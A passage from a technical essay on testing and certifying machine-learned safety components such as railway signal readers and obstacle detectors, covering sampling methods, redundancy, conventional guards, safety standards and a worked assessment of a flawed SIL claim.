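4. Count the images in each batch that fall into a "missed obstacle" class.
5. Estimate the probability that an image belongs to a class nobody has found yet, and treat all such images as missed obstacles.

The upper confidence limit on the error rate is

average rate over the batches + t × s / √b,

where b is the number of batches, s is the standard deviation of the rate between batches, and t comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for having estimated s from only a few batches.

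No public collection of real railway obstacles existed, so Peleska and colleagues illustrate the method with invented figures. They assume ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which makes 55 combinations. With three classes for each, there are 165 classes of missed obstacles and 165 of false alarms. If each kind of error occurs in 2% of images, the chance that an image falls into any particular class is about 0.00012.

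Working out how many images a batch needs is a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many packets of stickers someone has to buy to complete a set. With these figures, seeing all 330 error classes at least once takes about 53,000 images on average, and a batch of 72,000 has a 95% chance of including them all. At an error rate of 2%, eight such batches, or 576,000 images, bring the margin below 0.1 percentage points. The plain test needs about 188,000 images to reach the same margin.

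So the classes do not reduce the number of images needed. The batches are still random draws, and their average can't be more precise than a plain count of the same images. The method could reduce labelling, though. A new image that falls into a known class gets the verdict already given to that class, so in principle nobody has to look at it.

That saving requires every image in a class to have the same correct answer. But a class is defined only by the network's output. A photograph of an empty track and one of a cow that the network overlooked could be in the same class, because the network reports a clear track for both. Someone would therefore have to label many images from each class to check that they have the same correct answer.

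#### Classes that nobody has found

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) describes an earlier version of the method that includes a test for overlooked classes. The testers imagine one more class of missed obstacles, with an assumed probability, and calculate how many images they would need to find it. If they draw that many and find nothing new, they conclude that their list of classes is complete.

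The conclusion holds only for classes at least as common as the imagined one. At 95% confidence, ruling out an overlooked class of probability p takes about 3/p images, the same number as the ordinary zero-failure test. That is about 75 images for a target of 4%, but again 600,000 for the signal reader's SIL 1 limit.

Wiesbrock's more basic objection is that the method assumes the training and validation data are complete and representative, so it cannot detect bias or gaps in them. Wiesbrock also doubts that dividing the inputs this way makes sense for more complex recognition systems. The estimate for undiscovered classes only partly addresses the first objection. It covers classes that are rare in the source of the images, but if that source contains no rockfalls, the testers will never find the class that rockfalls belong to, however many images they draw. The remedy is again to collect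 the new images independently and in operation.

Dividing the inputs by visible conditions such as rain and darkness does not shorten the test either. Herd and colleagues keep a separate Bayesian estimate for each situation, so good results in clear weather add no confidence about fog. The separate estimates do show engineers where evidence is lacking, so they can direct the next tests there.

### Testing where failures are likely

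Most cases in a random sample are easy, and testers learn little from them. Importance sampling draws difficult cases more often than they occur in operation and corrects for this in the result. Let π(x) be the probability of input x in operation, q(x) its probability in the test, and F(x) equal to 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. The failure rate in operation is

Σ π(x) F(x) = Σ q(x) × [π(x)/q(x)] × F(x).

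The right-hand side is an average over the test distribution q, so testers can estimate it by drawing n cases from q, adding up the weights π(x)/q(x) of the cases that fail, and dividing by n.

Take the earlier example in which the signal reader misreads one red signal in a million in clear weather and one in 10,000 in fog, with 2% of red signals in fog and an overall error rate of 2.98 × 10⁻⁶. Suppose the testers use 10 million signals, half of them in fog. A foggy signal then has the weight 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and a clear one 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. They would expect 500 errors in fog and 5 in clear weather, which gives

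(500 × 0.04 + 5 × 1.96) / 10,000,000 = 2.98 × 10⁻⁶.

The result is correct but hardly more precise than before. A random sample of about 15 million would be just as precise, because the five errors in clear weather account for a third of the total and their number varies a lot by chance. If the reader misread only one signal in a billion in clear weather, the same 10 million cases would be as precise as about 240 million random ones. The gain is large only when nearly all failures occur in the conditions that the testers favour.

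If a test finds no failures, targeted sampling on its own raises the upper limit on the failure probability. Bishop and Povyakalo's rule for samples with the wrong mix sets this limit at 3/n times the largest weight, which here gives 5.9/n instead of 3/n. The limit is higher because the testers undersampled clear weather and cannot assume that it is harmless.

They can add that assumption themselves. If they assume that the reader errs at least 100 times as often in fog as in clear weather, its overall error rate is at most 0.0298 times its rate in fog. To show that it meets the SIL 1 limit, it then has to read only about 18,000 signals correctly in fog, instead of 600,000 in all conditions. But if fog is present 2% of the time, a fleet would encounter about 900,000 red signals before it had met 18,000 in fog. The method saves time only if the testers can produce fog in a simulator or send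 their trains where it is common.

#### Simulated driving

Simulators for driverless cars can produce dangerous situations on demand, which can greatly reduce the number of test miles needed. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios Based on Importance Sampling Techniques* (2017), Ding Zhao, Lam and colleagues studied what happens when another driver cuts in front of an automated car. They modelled these cut-ins on recorded human driving, made the dangerous ones more frequent, and weighted the results to correct for the change. This made the evaluation 2,000 to 20,000 times faster, so 1,000 simulated miles contained as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles of ordinary driving.

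Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the cars around the vehicle under test to make rare, dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. A 10,000-fold speed-up would reduce RAND's 275 million miles to 27,500.

These factors apply to the crashes that the simulation contains. Ding Zhao and colleagues studied frontal collisions after a cut-in, so their sample could not have shown that a car drives into closed construction zones, as Waymo's cars did. The factors also measure how quickly testers can estimate a crash rate in the simulator, so someone still has to show that the simulator resembles the road.

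#### A missing type of failure

Importance sampling is valid only if q(x) is above zero wherever the system can fail. Suppose low sun shines into the camera at one red signal in 1,000, and the reader misreads one in 100 of these. This adds 10⁻⁵ to its error rate, for a total of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice the SIL 1 limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Testers who sampled only fog and clear weather would still measure about 3 × 10⁻⁶ and pass the reader, and a larger sample would make them more confident in this wrong estimate.

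Including low sun very rarely is almost as bad. If it makes up one test case in 100,000, a test of a million cases contains about ten, and the reader has a 90% chance of getting them all right. In the other 10% of tests, a single error has a weight of 100 and pushes the estimate far too high. Ray and Thakkar point out that many methods for rare events give only a single estimate or an approximate interval. Guaranteed limits of the kind they use require bounded weights.

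One precaution is to draw half the cases from ordinary operation. No weight can then exceed 2, and a test without failures gives a limit of at most 6/n. In a test of a million cases, the ordinary half would contain about 500 red signals in low sun, and the reader would misread about five of them. But the ordinary half can reveal a type of failure that the testers forgot only if it is large enough to include an example, so the precaution undoes much of the reduction in test cases.

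### The four methods compared

| Method | Saving | Assumption in place of the missing tests | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior evidence | From 600,000 to 166,000 red signals at SIL 1, if the assessor is 90% sure of a rate ten times below the limit | The assessor's confidence is justified | Compare similar judgements about earlier systems with their later records |
| Partial proof | From 300 million to 300,000 cases, if the proof covers all but 0.1% of inputs | The proof describes real inputs correctly, and the uncovered share is no larger than stated | Check the proof by machine and measure the uncovered share on a random sample from operation |
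| Classes of images | No fewer images, but possibly less labelling | Every image in a class has the same correct answer, and the data include every kind of image | Label several images per class, and count how many newly collected images fit no class |
| Targeted sampling | From 600,000 to 18,000 red signals at SIL 1, if fog is at least 100 times as error-prone; factors of 1,000 to 100,000 in simulated driving | The testers know where failures occur and have left out no type of failure | Draw part of the sample from ordinary operation and look for failures outside the favoured conditions |

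## Sharing the safety task with other channels and conventional safeguards

A different system design can change the failure rate that the learned part has to meet, which none of those four methods does. A conventional device can take over the safety task, or the system can have several channels, each with its own route from sensor to output, so that an accident can happen only if all of them fail.

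### A conventional device that blocks dangerous decisions

Braband and Schäbe (2020) see two ways to use a learned system without an extensive safety assessment. Either a risk analysis shows that its errors cannot hurt anyone, so it needs no SIL, or a sufficiently simple conventional device with the required SIL blocks every dangerous decision. With such a device, the safety case can assume that the learned system is always wrong. The operator then needs a second sample only to show that the system works well enough to be useful.

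Railways already divide the task this way. As Peleska and colleagues explain, automatic train operation accelerates and brakes the train, while a separate system, automatic train protection, monitors its speed and position and applies the brakes if it is about to go too fast or beyond the track it may use. The protection system needs SIL 4. Because it limits what train operation can do, train operation can have a lower SIL and could include learned parts, for instance to save energy.

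The protection system could not pass a SIL 4 test either, since 300 million failure-free hours are as impractical for conventional software as for a neural network. Its safety case depends instead on a specification that people can read and a program they can check against it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that such prior confidence also makes testing more productive. A run of n hours without a failure makes another 10n likely if the assessor is already 95% sure that the system has no dangerous fault, but gives only even odds of another n if the assessor knows nothing about the system.

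Driverless metros have been in service for decades, including the METEOR line in Paris since 1998. They run on closed tracks, usually with platform screen doors, so they have little need to recognise people on the line. In 2023, Peleska and colleagues knew of prototypes for open railways, but of no unstaffed train there with full type certification.

### What a simple device can check

A conventional checker is possible if the danger can be expressed as a limit on something that ordinary sensors can measure, and if there is a safe action to take when the limit is reached. Speed limits and separation distances qualify. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect that the aircraft is leaving the block, and a conventional guidance system can bring it back.

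Recognising an unknown obstacle is different, because a fallen tree, a cow and a person share no simple measurement. The closest conventional equivalent is probably the automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars, but Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that it could fully guard a self-driving car. It is designed for forward collisions, whereas a study of 5.9 million American road accidents needed 37 categories to classify them. In tests by the American Automobile Association, these systems had some effect on rear-end collisions but none on sideways collisions at intersections. Bloomfield and Rushby also mention the opposing view that the cause of a collision hardly matters in the last second before it, because the car can only brake or swerve.

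A full check of the signal reader would need the signal's colour from another source, such as a trackside transmitter. But a train that receives this information does not need to read the signal, and Peleska and colleagues call for learned signal recognition only on lines without such equipment.

A map of the line allows a partial check. If the reader reports no signal where the map shows one, the train brakes. This protects against signals the reader overlooks, but not against red signals it reads as green. The reader becomes more likely to pass its test, because overlooked signals no longer count as dangerous errors. The test stays the same length, however, because the remaining errors still have to stay below the same limit. Testers could shorten it only if they could show beforehand that, for example, nine in ten dangerous errors are overlooked signals. They could then permit ten times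 as many dangerous errors in total, and SIL 1 would require 60,000 red signals without an error of either kind instead of 600,000.

Where no checker exists, the operator can sometimes change the task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track, away from cars and pedestrians, so that it no longer needs sophisticated perception.

### Multiplying failure probabilities

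Suppose two channels watch for the same danger, and the train brakes if either reports it. If each fails once in 10,000 demands and they fail independently, both fail together once in 100 million:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸.

Testers can demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ for each of the two channels with the same 30,000 failure-free cases. Demonstrating 10⁻⁸ directly would take 300 million such cases.

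The calculation changes if some failures have a common cause. Let β be the share of each channel's failures that come from a cause affecting both. Engineers use this beta-factor model for redundant hardware. If p is the failure probability of one channel, the probability that both fail is

βp + (1 − β)²p².

The first term soon dominates, as the table shows for p = 10⁻⁴.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that both fail | Compared with independence | Failure-free cases to demonstrate it directly |
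|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁸ | the same | 300 million |
| 0.01% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 times worse | 150 million |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 times worse | 27 million |
| 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 100 times worse | 3 million |
| 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 500 times worse | 600,000 |

A third channel would hardly help at 5% if the common cause affected it too. The probability that all three fail would still be about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

Braking whenever any channel reports danger also reduces availability. Two channels that each raise a false alarm on 1% of clear track would together stop the train needlessly almost twice as often as one.

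### Why learned channels fail on the same inputs

Two channels can fail together without influencing each other at all, simply because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose the train has two signal readers, each with the error rates used earlier, one in a million in clear weather and one in 10,000 in fog. In either kind of weather, they err independently. If 2% of red signals are in fog, the probability that both misread the same one is

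0.98 × (10⁻⁶)² + 0.02 × (10⁻⁴)² ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Multiplying the two readers' overall error rates, each 2.98 × 10⁻⁶, gives 8.9 × 10⁻¹², which understates the rate at which they fail together by a factor of 23. If low sun also shines into the camera at one red signal in 1,000, and each reader misreads one in 100 of these, the readers fail together at about one red signal in 10 million. That is 600 times the rate that multiplying their new overall error rates would give.

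Training on similar data makes this worse, because channels with the same gaps in their data tend to make errors on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that found a similar problem in conventional software, where separately written versions of one program failed together significantly more often than independence predicts. One reason it gives is that programmers with the same background tend to misread an ambiguous specification in the same way. In a learned system, the training data take the place of the specification.

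Recent measurements on language models show strongly correlated errors:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models from different companies on 568 questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, whereas those of human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 models estimate quantities. The average correlation between the errors of two models was 0.83, or about 0.65 with less weight on extreme values. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.
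- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer. One pair from different companies did so on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models were more alike, which is awkward for an engineer who wants the two best channels.

These models answered questions rather than recognising obstacles, and they erred far more often than once in 10,000. Most of the correlations also describe how far off the answers were, so an engineer cannot use them as values of β. But the correlations do show that using a different manufacturer does not guarantee different errors.

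*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) proposes measuring the overlap directly for object detectors. Suppose an image contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. At least one detector is right about two thirds of the objects, and both are right about one third. The combined system's accuracy must lie between these two figures. A rule that accepts a single detection will include the bicycle, but no combination rule can recover the dog.

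Using different kinds of sensor helps more than running different networks on the same camera's images. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting a radar. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that software faults can freeze or delay sensor data before the system combines it, and that a calibration fault can shift positions while every sensor still appears to work normally. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers instead of by the number of sensors. For example, a radar can confirm an obstacle on the track, but it cannot back up the signal reader because it cannot detect the colour of a light.

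### Testing for joint failures

Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply two channels' failure probabilities, 10⁻⁴ by 10⁻⁴, and say there is no feasible way to validate that the failures are independent. If both channels pass 30,000 cases, we can be 95% confident that each fails at most once in 10,000 demands. But the results would look the same if the channels always failed together, so the tests only support the same limit of 10⁻⁴ for joint failures.

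To show that the overlap is small, testers have to collect failures of one channel and check whether the other fails on the same cases. Showing that the second channel shares fewer than 5% of the first one's failures takes about 3/0.05, or 60, failures with none in common. At one failure in 10,000 cases, that means 600,000 cases, as many as a direct test for a joint failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Showing that the overlap is below 0.01% would take 30,000 failures, and so 300 million cases. Redundancy makes the system safer, but a proof by testing alone still needs as large a sample as before, and using a smaller one depends on an argument about why the channels fail.

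### Six channels for SIL 3

Peleska and colleagues, whose class-based tests the previous section described, make such an argument for unstaffed freight trains. They set the tolerable rate of missed obstacles at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit for SIL 3, because a freight train endangers fewer people in a collision than a passenger train. Trains carrying dangerous goods would still have a driver.

Their obstacle detector consists of three modules with two channels each. In each module, one channel could be a neural network and the other conventional image processing. The train stops unless all three modules agree that the track is clear, so it hits an obstacle only if all six channels miss it. Peleska and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, and that a train meets an obstacle, or conditions too poor for its cameras, twice in 24 hours. This gives

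2/24 × (0.04 × 0.04)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

almost 300 times below the limit. It is even below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the most that anyone may claim at SIL 4, although each channel misses one obstacle in 25.

The result depends on all six channels being independent. Peleska and colleagues rely on separate cameras, processors and power supplies to make the hardware independent. They accept that fog or a sandstorm can affect every camera, but expect at least one of the two channels in a module to detect that its images have become blank or noisy. The three modules would differ in their training and recognition software.

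The hardest part is to show that the two channels in a module don't miss the same obstacles. Peleska and colleagues propose to identify the pixels that led each channel to its answer and to test statistically whether the two sets are independent. For example, one channel might recognise a car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. But two good detectors should both use pixels from the part of the image where the car is, so they would probably fail this test. Even channels that rely on different features could miss the same car, since deep snow could hide the wheels and the grille at once.

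For a single module, counting the joint misses would be simpler. If the channels are independent, 10,000 obstacles should produce about 16 joint misses. Counting no longer works for all six channels together, because the limit allows them to jointly miss only about 1.2 obstacles in a million. Demonstrating that rate takes 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss. At two obstacles a day, one train would need 3,400 years to encounter that many. This is about 30 million hours, the same as SIL 3 requires of any system.

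The argument is also very sensitive to common causes. If 5% of each channel's misses had a cause that affected all six, the train would miss an obstacle about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour. That rate is 1,700 times the limit and too high even for SIL 1. To stay within the limit, the channels could share no more than about one miss in 33,000.

The 4% is also an assumption, based on published error rates for trains at up to 120 km/h. Peleska and colleagues tried their method for finding image classes only on handwritten digits. They also acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults, so they turn to newer standards for the learned part. Their conclusion that such trains are certifiable today is therefore premature. They have shown which failure rates would be sufficient, but not that any real detector achieves them.

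### Guards and layers of defence

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to assume as little as possible about a system's learned parts. They argue that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of anything on which safety depends, and that this is not feasible for a neural network. They would surround the learned part with simpler guards, the last of which is conventional, and rest the safety claim on that last guard.

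A guard may itself have to perceive the world, a difficulty they discuss at length. A conventional program can check whether a self-driving car's next manoeuvre would hit anything in the car's model of its surroundings. But if learned perception builds that model and has missed a pedestrian, the program will approve a manoeuvre that hits her. Giving the guard its own learned perception makes it harder to assure, and the guard may again fail in the same cases as the system it checks.

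Combining several sensors can also introduce new faults. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, so it never correctly predicted her path.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose layers of protection like those in nuclear power stations. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in if the plant approaches the edge of its safe range, and an assured shutdown system is the last resort. In a car, a second learned system could prevent most of the dangerous situations that the first one creates, with conventional emergency braking as a backup to both. The second system would get no credit for safety, but would be there to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers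 to tolerate. Because one kind of emergency response does not suit every road, they also suggest several conventional guards, each for a narrow set of conditions, and an assured detector that selects the right one.

If the last guard is conventional and covers the whole hazard, engineers can justify multiplying after all, though with a different number. Instead of the guard's failure rate, they use the probability that it contains any dangerous design fault. This was settled when the guard was built, so it does not depend on which inputs arrive. In the worst case, a faulty guard fails whenever the learned part does. The probability of a joint failure is then at most

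p × π,

where p is the learned part's failure probability and π is the probability that the guard has a fault. With p = 10⁻⁴, which takes 30,000 cases to show, and an assessor who is 99% sure of the guard, the result is 10⁻⁶ before the guard's hardware failures. Getting down to 10⁻⁸ would require the assessor to be 99.99% sure, which is hard to justify even for a short program.

This calculation does not apply to two learned channels, because it requires one channel that could plausibly be free of faults. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) consider any learned model with a real-world task unlikely to be fault-free, because its failures are too easy to find.

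## Judging a claim: what standards accept and a worked assessment

Once engineers have collected their evidence for a chosen design, they have to convince an assessor, usually someone from an inspection company or an independent department, who checks safety claims against the applicable standard. For learned systems, assessors have little to check those claims against. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), acknowledges that there are no generally agreed norms for good safety practice with AI and expects developers to fill the gap with alternative safety arguments. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) adds that there is not yet a concrete, systematic method accepted by notified bodies, the organisations that EU states authorise to examine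 products before sale.

### The entry on artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

Part 3 of IEC 61508 rates software techniques for each SIL. In the 2010 edition, which is still current, one table lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended from SIL 2 to SIL 4. A developer may still use a technique that is not recommended after justifying it to the assessor, and the entry covers much less than its name suggests, so it does not ban learned systems above SIL 1.

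The explanation in Part 7, which Braband and Schäbe quote, describes AI that supports a control system by forecasting faults from trends, correcting them and helping with maintenance. It adds that the rules might come directly from the specification and could be checked against it. That sounds more like the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s than a neural network trained on images. The next entry in the table, dynamic reconfiguration, has the same rating. Braband and Schäbe explain both ratings by saying that a control system that repairs or rearranges itself after a fault becomes unpredictable.

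The entry does not apply to the signal reader, because it reads signals whether or not anything else on the train is faulty. Braband and Schäbe are convincing on this point. They also argue that a learned system can still meet the standard's demand for predictability in a statistical sense. Testers can put an upper limit on the rate at which the reader misreads red signals, even though nobody can foresee which ones it will misread.

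This second step is a proposal, and the standard does not require assessors to accept it. Braband and Schäbe also recommend that developers disclose the model to the assessor and that critical systems be restricted to types of model that are easier to analyse.

### Operating experience and Annex D

Annex D of Part 7 is the part of IEC 61508 closest to a test on a second sample. It gives guidance on applying the zero-failure formula to existing software. For railways, the nearest equivalent is in the 2003 edition of EN 50129, which recommended a million hours of operation for SIL 3 and 4. Both texts were written for conventional software, so neither covers keeping test cases out of training.

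Ladkin and Littlewood find the 2010 version of Annex D sparse and sometimes misleading. Its techniques are intended only for people competent in statistics, yet it covers much less than a basic statistics course. Assessors told Ladkin that a sizeable number of developers want to just "put in the numbers", reading off SIL 2, 3 or 4 from the hours they have logged. The formula produces a result even when its conditions do not hold.

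One of their examples is the Linux kernel, which leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up because its random-number generator uses the leftover contents as a starting value. Each run begins with traces of the previous one, so the runs are not strictly independent. The effect on the failure rate is probably tiny, but a developer who only counted hours would never have discovered the dependence.

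Ladkin and Littlewood want the safety case to show that the formula's conditions hold, as well as list the hours. Even then, they say, statistics alone are rarely enough, and an assessor usually also needs to know how the software works inside. This is harder for a neural network than for a conventional program, because a diagram of the network's layers explains very little about why it reads a signal as red.

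The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Voting on IEC's final drafts of Parts 1, 3 and 7 closed on 13 November 2026. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 7 rewrites Annex D to include tables of failure-free demands and hours, a clause on the conditions under which past operation is a guide to future use, and examples of what can go wrong. As written, the new annex answers much of the criticism.

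The same draft removes the explanation of artificial intelligence and marks its place "Not Used". IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 covers AI only by referring to outside guidance. Its annex on "data driven systems" appears, from its headings, to concern equipment that engineers configure with parameters, not systems that learn from data. IEC's list of changes for the final version of Part 3 does not mention AI. An assessor who now objects that AI is "not recommended" will therefore probably lose that basis for objecting in 2027, with no new rule to replace it.

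### Standards written for AI

The outside guidance will probably include ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI used as a tool to develop safety functions. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that it explains why some conventional measures fail for learned models. Code coverage, for instance, records which lines of a program the tests have run, but this is almost no evidence of how a network will behave, because its behaviour lies in its parameters.

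TR 5469 is a technical report, so it can only advise. Its successor, TS 22440, was still in development in 2026. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards institute DIN, Part 1 will contain requirements for the same three situations, and developers will use it with the existing functional safety standards, so failure rates should still come from the SIL tables. BSI, the British standards body, describes the series as covering all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning.

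Car makers have ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, explain that its key deliverable is a safety case, which Kläs and colleagues call an assurance case. They say that TR 5469 does not consider safety cases, but Locherer and colleagues list it among the standards that mandate one. A technical report cannot mandate anything, so a developer who follows TR 5469 can choose whether to produce a safety case.

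| Text | Status in December 2026 | Failure rate | Sample size | Independent test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | Current | Yes, for each SIL | In Annex D, as guidance | Independent test runs, but nothing on training data |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Final vote closed, publication expected in early 2027 | Yes, for each SIL | In the draft of Annex D | Draft leaves AI to outside guidance |
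| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 | No | No | Advice only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development | Left to the functional safety standards | None announced | Not settled before publication |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | No | No | Yes, as part of the safety argument |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | No | No | Yes, but without saying how much |

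TÜV Austria's scheme asks for more than most of these texts, because it makes a statistical test on independent data compulsory.

### European law and the British nuclear regulator

The Machinery Regulation does not cover trains, but it will cover similar systems in factories, such as a camera that stops a circular saw when a hand comes too close. It requires a notified body to examine safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Wolny and colleagues take this to mean systems that continue to learn in use, which would leave out a frozen model. Locherer and colleagues apply it to safety components that use machine learning in general, though they note that neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act defines "self-evolving". The narrower reading seems to fit the wording better, since a frozen model does not evolve.

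Even a frozen model may need an outside examination. Wolny and colleagues explain that a device for detecting people can require examination by a notified body if there is no harmonised standard for it, meaning a standard that manufacturers can follow to be presumed compliant. As the law stood in 2025, this examination also placed the device in the AI Act's high-risk class, so the legal duties for the same product could depend on whether a harmonised standard had been finished.

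For high-risk systems, the AI Act gives the notified body access to the data and the trained model, according to Locherer and colleagues. It can also ask for further evidence, and the developer may have to retrain the model if the data prove inadequate. An assessor could use these powers to check most of what matters about a second sample. But an amendment has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

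Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has been looking into AI since 2020 and has not set a number either. It supported trial safety cases in 2023, and in 2024 it published its own approach and a joint paper with the American and Canadian regulators. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for the regulator, mostly assumes that a system stops learning before it enters service. Otherwise someone would have to show that every change the system could make to itself is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. The report describes using completely independent test data as typical practice. It says the mix of these data may differ from that of the training data as long as it matches what the system will meet in operation.

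### A submission for the signal reader

Suppose a developer asks an assessor to approve the signal reader and offers only the sentence "one million images without error, hence SIL 3" as evidence. The developer divided 3 by a million to get an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶. In the table for functions that act on demand, this would be good enough even for SIL 4, so the developer considers SIL 3 a modest claim.

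The assessor first asks where the images come from. They show 20,000 approaches to red signals, with 50 images of each. The train makes one decision per approach, so the test contains 20,000 cases and the limit is 3/20,000, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per red signal.

This correction makes the limit 50 times higher, at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is still in the SIL 3 band for functions that act on demand. The claim fails because the on-demand limits are for functions that act at most about once a year, and this one acts once an hour, each time the train meets a red signal. The corrected limit is therefore 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 15 times the SIL 1 limit for the whole function and 30 times the half that the reader may use.

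A fleet of 500 trains meets about 2 million red signals a year. If the reader's error rate were 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, the fleet would misread 300 of them a year, compared with one every ten years at the reader's SIL 3 limit.

The assessor could reject the submission at this point. But the developer will probably return with more approaches, and any other mistakes in the test would spoil the larger sample too, so it makes sense to continue the assessment.

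#### What "without error" means

Even a model that gets 99% of images right would make 10,000 errors in a million. So the assessor asks what the developer counted as an error. If the developer counted only approaches on which the train would have run past a red signal, a count of zero is believable. But if the model classified all million images correctly, some of them have probably leaked into the training data.

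#### Tuning on the test data

The next question is who has used the 20,000 approaches, and when. If the developer froze the reader first and then ran it on them once, the limit stays at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. Suppose instead that the developer tried 40 finished versions on them and submitted one that made no errors. The formula for choosing between versions then gives

(ln 40 + ln 20) / 20,000 = 3.3 × 10⁻⁴.

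If the developer's engineers looked at the errors of earlier versions and retrained the reader to remove them, the problem is much worse, because the approaches have become tuning data and support no limit at all. But if 5,000 of the approaches date from after the freeze and nobody used them for anything else, those 5,000 still support a limit of 6 × 10⁻⁴.

#### Missing weather

All the recordings date from May to August, so none of them shows snow. If the train meets 1% of its red signals in snow, the limit rises to just over 10⁻².

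Only about 200 approaches in snow without a dangerous error would fix this, provided they come from many different days and signals. They would give the sample the right mix and bring the limit back to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. A SIL 1 test of 600,000 approaches would need about 6,000 in snow. The operator could also switch the reader off whenever it snows, but the assessor would then want to know what detects the snow and how often that detection fails.

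#### Labels and discarded recordings

Suppose another neural network proposed the correct answers and people confirmed them. An audit of 3,000 approaches found no wrong answers, which shows only that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong. Adding this 10⁻³ to the test result raises the limit from 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to about 1.2 × 10⁻³. The developer could remove most of this doubt by checking the answers for all 20,000 approaches against the interlocking's command log.

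The assessor should also ask how many recordings there were before anyone cleaned the data. If the developer recorded 20,400 approaches and threw away 400 because the images were blurred, those 400 may well have been the hardest. They count as cases if a train in service would have had to act on the same blurred images. If the testers cannot recover and score them, the worst case is that all 400 are errors, which is about 2% of all approaches.

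The developer should first address the missing snow data and the 400 discarded approaches, because better labels would hardly lower the limit while those are still missing.

#### Retraining after the test

Finally, the assessor finds that the files from the test differ from those that will go on the train. The developer explains that the reader was stopping at too many green signals and that retraining has fixed this. The new version has not read any of the 20,000 red signals, so the submission contains no evidence about it.

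If the developer has never seen the recordings, the testers can replay them. At 20 seconds per approach, this takes ten computers about 11 hours. If the new version makes no errors either, the limit is (ln 2 + ln 20)/20,000, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, allowing for two attempts.

Like retraining, storing a network's parameters with fewer digits can change its answers. Developers often do this so that the network runs faster on a small computer. Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions apply to the machine code on the actual hardware, so the testers should run the version that will be installed, on the same type of computer.

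#### What the assessor can offer instead

The assessor has to refuse both SIL 3 and SIL 1, but the developer can complete a SIL 1 test in a year with the fleet of 500 trains.

In the meantime the reader could work as an aid to the driver. Braband and Schäbe say that assistance systems normally need no SIL if a human can always override them. During this time the operator could build up the sample for SIL 1 by comparing the reader's answers with the signalling log. A risk analysis would have to confirm that drivers keep watching the signals themselves and do not come to rely on the reader.

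Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, propose leaving safety to conventional equipment, as Bloomfield and Rushby do, instead of trying to prove the learned part safe. They cite the two 1993 papers on very low failure rates as showing that assurance from testing alone is not feasible. That conclusion is right for the SIL 3 claim here but too sweeping for SIL 1.

In one of their designs, a monitor watches the state of the equipment and decides in every control cycle whether the AI or the older control program is in charge. The assessor then has to examine three claims, none of which requires the AI to be right:

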